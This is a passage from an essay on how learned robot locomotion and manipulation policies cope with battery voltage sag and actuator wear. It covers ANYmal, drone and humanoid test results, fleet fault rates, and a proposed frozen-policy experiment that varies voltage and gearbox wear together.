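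| Event | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power burst and voltage sag in the bicycle robot's jump | 0.25 s | Hardware |
| Estimate of the robot's condition settles after a sudden change | 0.4 s | Simulation |
| Drone at 14 volts reaches the floor after it starts braking | 0.5 s | Calculation |
| Pushed humanoid with overheated ankles leans by 21 degrees | 1 s | Calculation |
| ANYmal goes out of control with a poorly modelled policy | 3 s | Hardware |
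| Minitaur adapts its policy's weights | 150 s | Hardware |
| ANYmal uses 80% of its charge | 82 min | Hardware |
| Gears wear noticeably | Weeks to years | Hardware |

The three-second figure comes from Bjelonic and colleagues, who ran a policy trained without an actuator model on ANYmal until a crane had to catch the robot. When Cha and colleagues simulated soft, rough ground, policies trained with ordinary randomization collapsed within 6 seconds, but two trained with random forces lasted 12 and 52 seconds.

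The optimists have the better case when hardware changes slowly. ANYmal's charge fell by about 1% a minute, so even a 150-second update would finish before the battery had changed much. A robot that walks slowly may not need to detect the discharge. Bjelonic and colleagues tested frozen policies on a running track, where ANYmal covered 4.1 kilometres as its charge fell from 95% to 15%, and a second quadruped, Tytan, covered 6.1 kilometres as its charge fell from 98% to 5%. The speeds they report are averages for the whole run, which could hide a gradual slowdown.

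At higher speed in the same study, however, ANYmal ran at about 4 metres per second in simulation but peaked near 3 on hardware, because the battery limited its current to 32 amperes. Such a limit cannot be detected until the robot first moves fast enough to reveal it.

Estimates from recent motion are too slow to catch a voltage sag within one manoeuvre. The drone at 14 volts hits the floor at about the time its estimate would become useful. A direct voltage reading is faster, but Sánchez Roncero and colleagues gave their drone policy a reading averaged over about 10 seconds and left quicker changes to the firmware's compensation. They found that a policy trained with a 54-millisecond filter was less reliable at the highest speed.

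How much a correct reading helped also depended on the task. In the team's simulated test with swapped voltage readings, accuracy on the circle fell most clearly when a battery at 4.20 volts was paired with readings from one at 3.70. In racing, a false reading slowed the laps by 1.84% at 3.70 volts but had almost no average effect at 4.20. Detection therefore deserves more effort for some motions than for others.

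The choice of approach also depends on whether the first failure does any harm. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) records 38 falls of a mid-sized research robot, and the team had it running again within 3 to 5 seconds after most of them. A fall can be an acceptable way to discover a weak motor in such a robot, but not in a 100-kilogram machine near people. Training for the heavier machine has to cover voltage sag in advance, as it did for the monkey-bar humanoid.

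Researchers could test this directly with a programmable power supply. They would lower the voltage shortly before a jump, reducing the lead time from two seconds to zero across trials, and compare how often an adaptive policy and a copy with a frozen estimate fail. The adaptive policy's practical detection time is the shortest lead time at which it fails less often than the copy.

### What short tests show about months of use

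Short tests can be justified if voltage, temperature, friction, backlash and a few similar quantities completely describe a robot's condition. Months of use would then be a sequence of such conditions, and engineers could reproduce each one in the laboratory and test it in minutes.

Most published tests cover only well-maintained robots and are very short. *ReLoco* (2026) reports that the Tiangong 3.0 humanoid walked and ran outdoors for about 10 minutes in total without a fall. If falls occur at a constant rate, this result rules out only rates above 18 an hour, with 95% confidence. Showing that a robot falls less than once in 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a fall. Even that would not be enough for an ageing robot, because its fall rate probably rises as it wears.

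The policy also affects how its robot ages. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a quadruped with wheels on its feet. The first learned policy mostly drove on the wheels, which concentrated load and heat in certain joints and prevented long runs, though it could easily have passed a one-minute test of speed and balance. The team kept that policy for stairs and trained another for flat ground that also lifts the feet.

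Some faults are also missing from any list of joint parameters. Berkeley Humanoid's only two hardware failures came from loose screws and glue.

Fleets accumulate operating hours much faster than single robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots practised manipulation tasks and pooled their data to improve a shared policy. Across the fleet, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or roughly once per 35 robot-hours, and faults took up 1.3% of total robot time. The resulting policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2% of trials, depending on the task. Each task had 120 trials, split between two robots that had supplied no training data.

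This is fairly good evidence that one policy can work on robots it has never controlled, although two robots are a small sample. It provides little evidence about ageing, because the researchers kept updating the policy during the run and did not study wear.

The fleet's results also show why uptime is a poor measure of a policy. A robot that drops a phone still counts as running, and in the phone-packaging task the policy succeeded in only 79.2% of trials before fleet learning began. Companies that advertise high uptime may have achieved it by replacing worn joints, swapping batteries or updating the policy, and without records of those changes, the uptime figure mostly reflects maintenance.

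None of these studies set out to follow one frozen policy as its robot aged. A shorter experiment could show whether such long-term tracking is necessary. A team would collect gearboxes worn by months of service and wear others on a test rig until their friction, backlash and stiffness match. If the same policy fails equally often with both sets, short tests on artificially worn parts can fairly replace long use. If it fails more often with the service-worn gearboxes, they differ in some important way that those three measurements don't capture.

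### A decisive test with one frozen policy

A single experiment could largely address all three disputes. It would require a legged robot in a loose safety harness, a policy whose weights and estimates stay fixed, and a way to vary voltage and wear independently.

The team would set the voltage with a programmable supply and an adjustable series resistance, so that it could vary charge and battery age independently. The resistance is needed to reproduce voltage sag under load. Bjelonic and colleagues powered their single-motor bench from four car batteries to imitate a perfect voltage source, which suited their measurements but would hide sag here. To test wear, the team would fit actuators that it had worn to three measured levels, and check friction and backlash on cold joints before and after each block of trials.

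Testing low voltage and actuator wear separately is not enough, because a robot may tolerate each one alone but fail when they occur together. Three voltages and three levels of wear give nine combinations to test. Suppose a joint can supply 20 newton-metres of torque and needs 12 for a recovery step. A low battery cuts the supply to 15, which is still enough. Wear adds 4 newton-metres of friction, which raises the requirement to 16, and the joint can still meet that on a full battery. With both changes, the joint needs 16 but can supply only 15, so the robot falls.

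Some test conditions should lie outside the training range, such as a lower voltage or twice the highest friction used in simulation. Others should combine values that appeared in training separately but never together. The motions should include slow walking, fast running, a jump and recovery from a push.

Trial order matters because, as *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) notes, nobody can repeat exactly the same conditions on a physical robot. *Energy-Aware Open-Vocabulary Detection Scheduling for Low-Power Robotic Autonomy* (2026) reports running 40 trials in a separate block for each policy and acknowledges that changes in battery state or temperature may have affected the comparison. The voltage should therefore change in random order within each gearbox block, and every block should include some trials at full voltage to reveal drift.

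Results should list every fall, exceeded limit and protective shutdown alongside the average reward, because the choice of what to count can change the conclusion. In ReLoco's recovery test, the robot got up after all 34 falls in which the policy stayed active. But 8 of the 47 kicks triggered the hardware protection, so the robot stayed up or recovered in 39 of 47 trials, or 83%.

Rare failures take many trials to measure. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 5% rate, the team needs about 280 trials in each condition. Nine conditions would take roughly 2,500 trials for each motion, or 84 hours at two minutes per trial. Distinguishing 5% from 25% takes only about 50 trials per condition, so the team could use a shorter first round to find the conditions where the policy fails often before spending weeks on the rest.

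The test would then use the same conditions for a widely randomized policy, an adaptive policy and a policy behind a safety filter. The filter's guarantee depends on prediction errors, which this test would measure. Each policy needs equally worn parts. Because every fall can loosen a joint, the last policy tested must not run on parts that the others have damaged.
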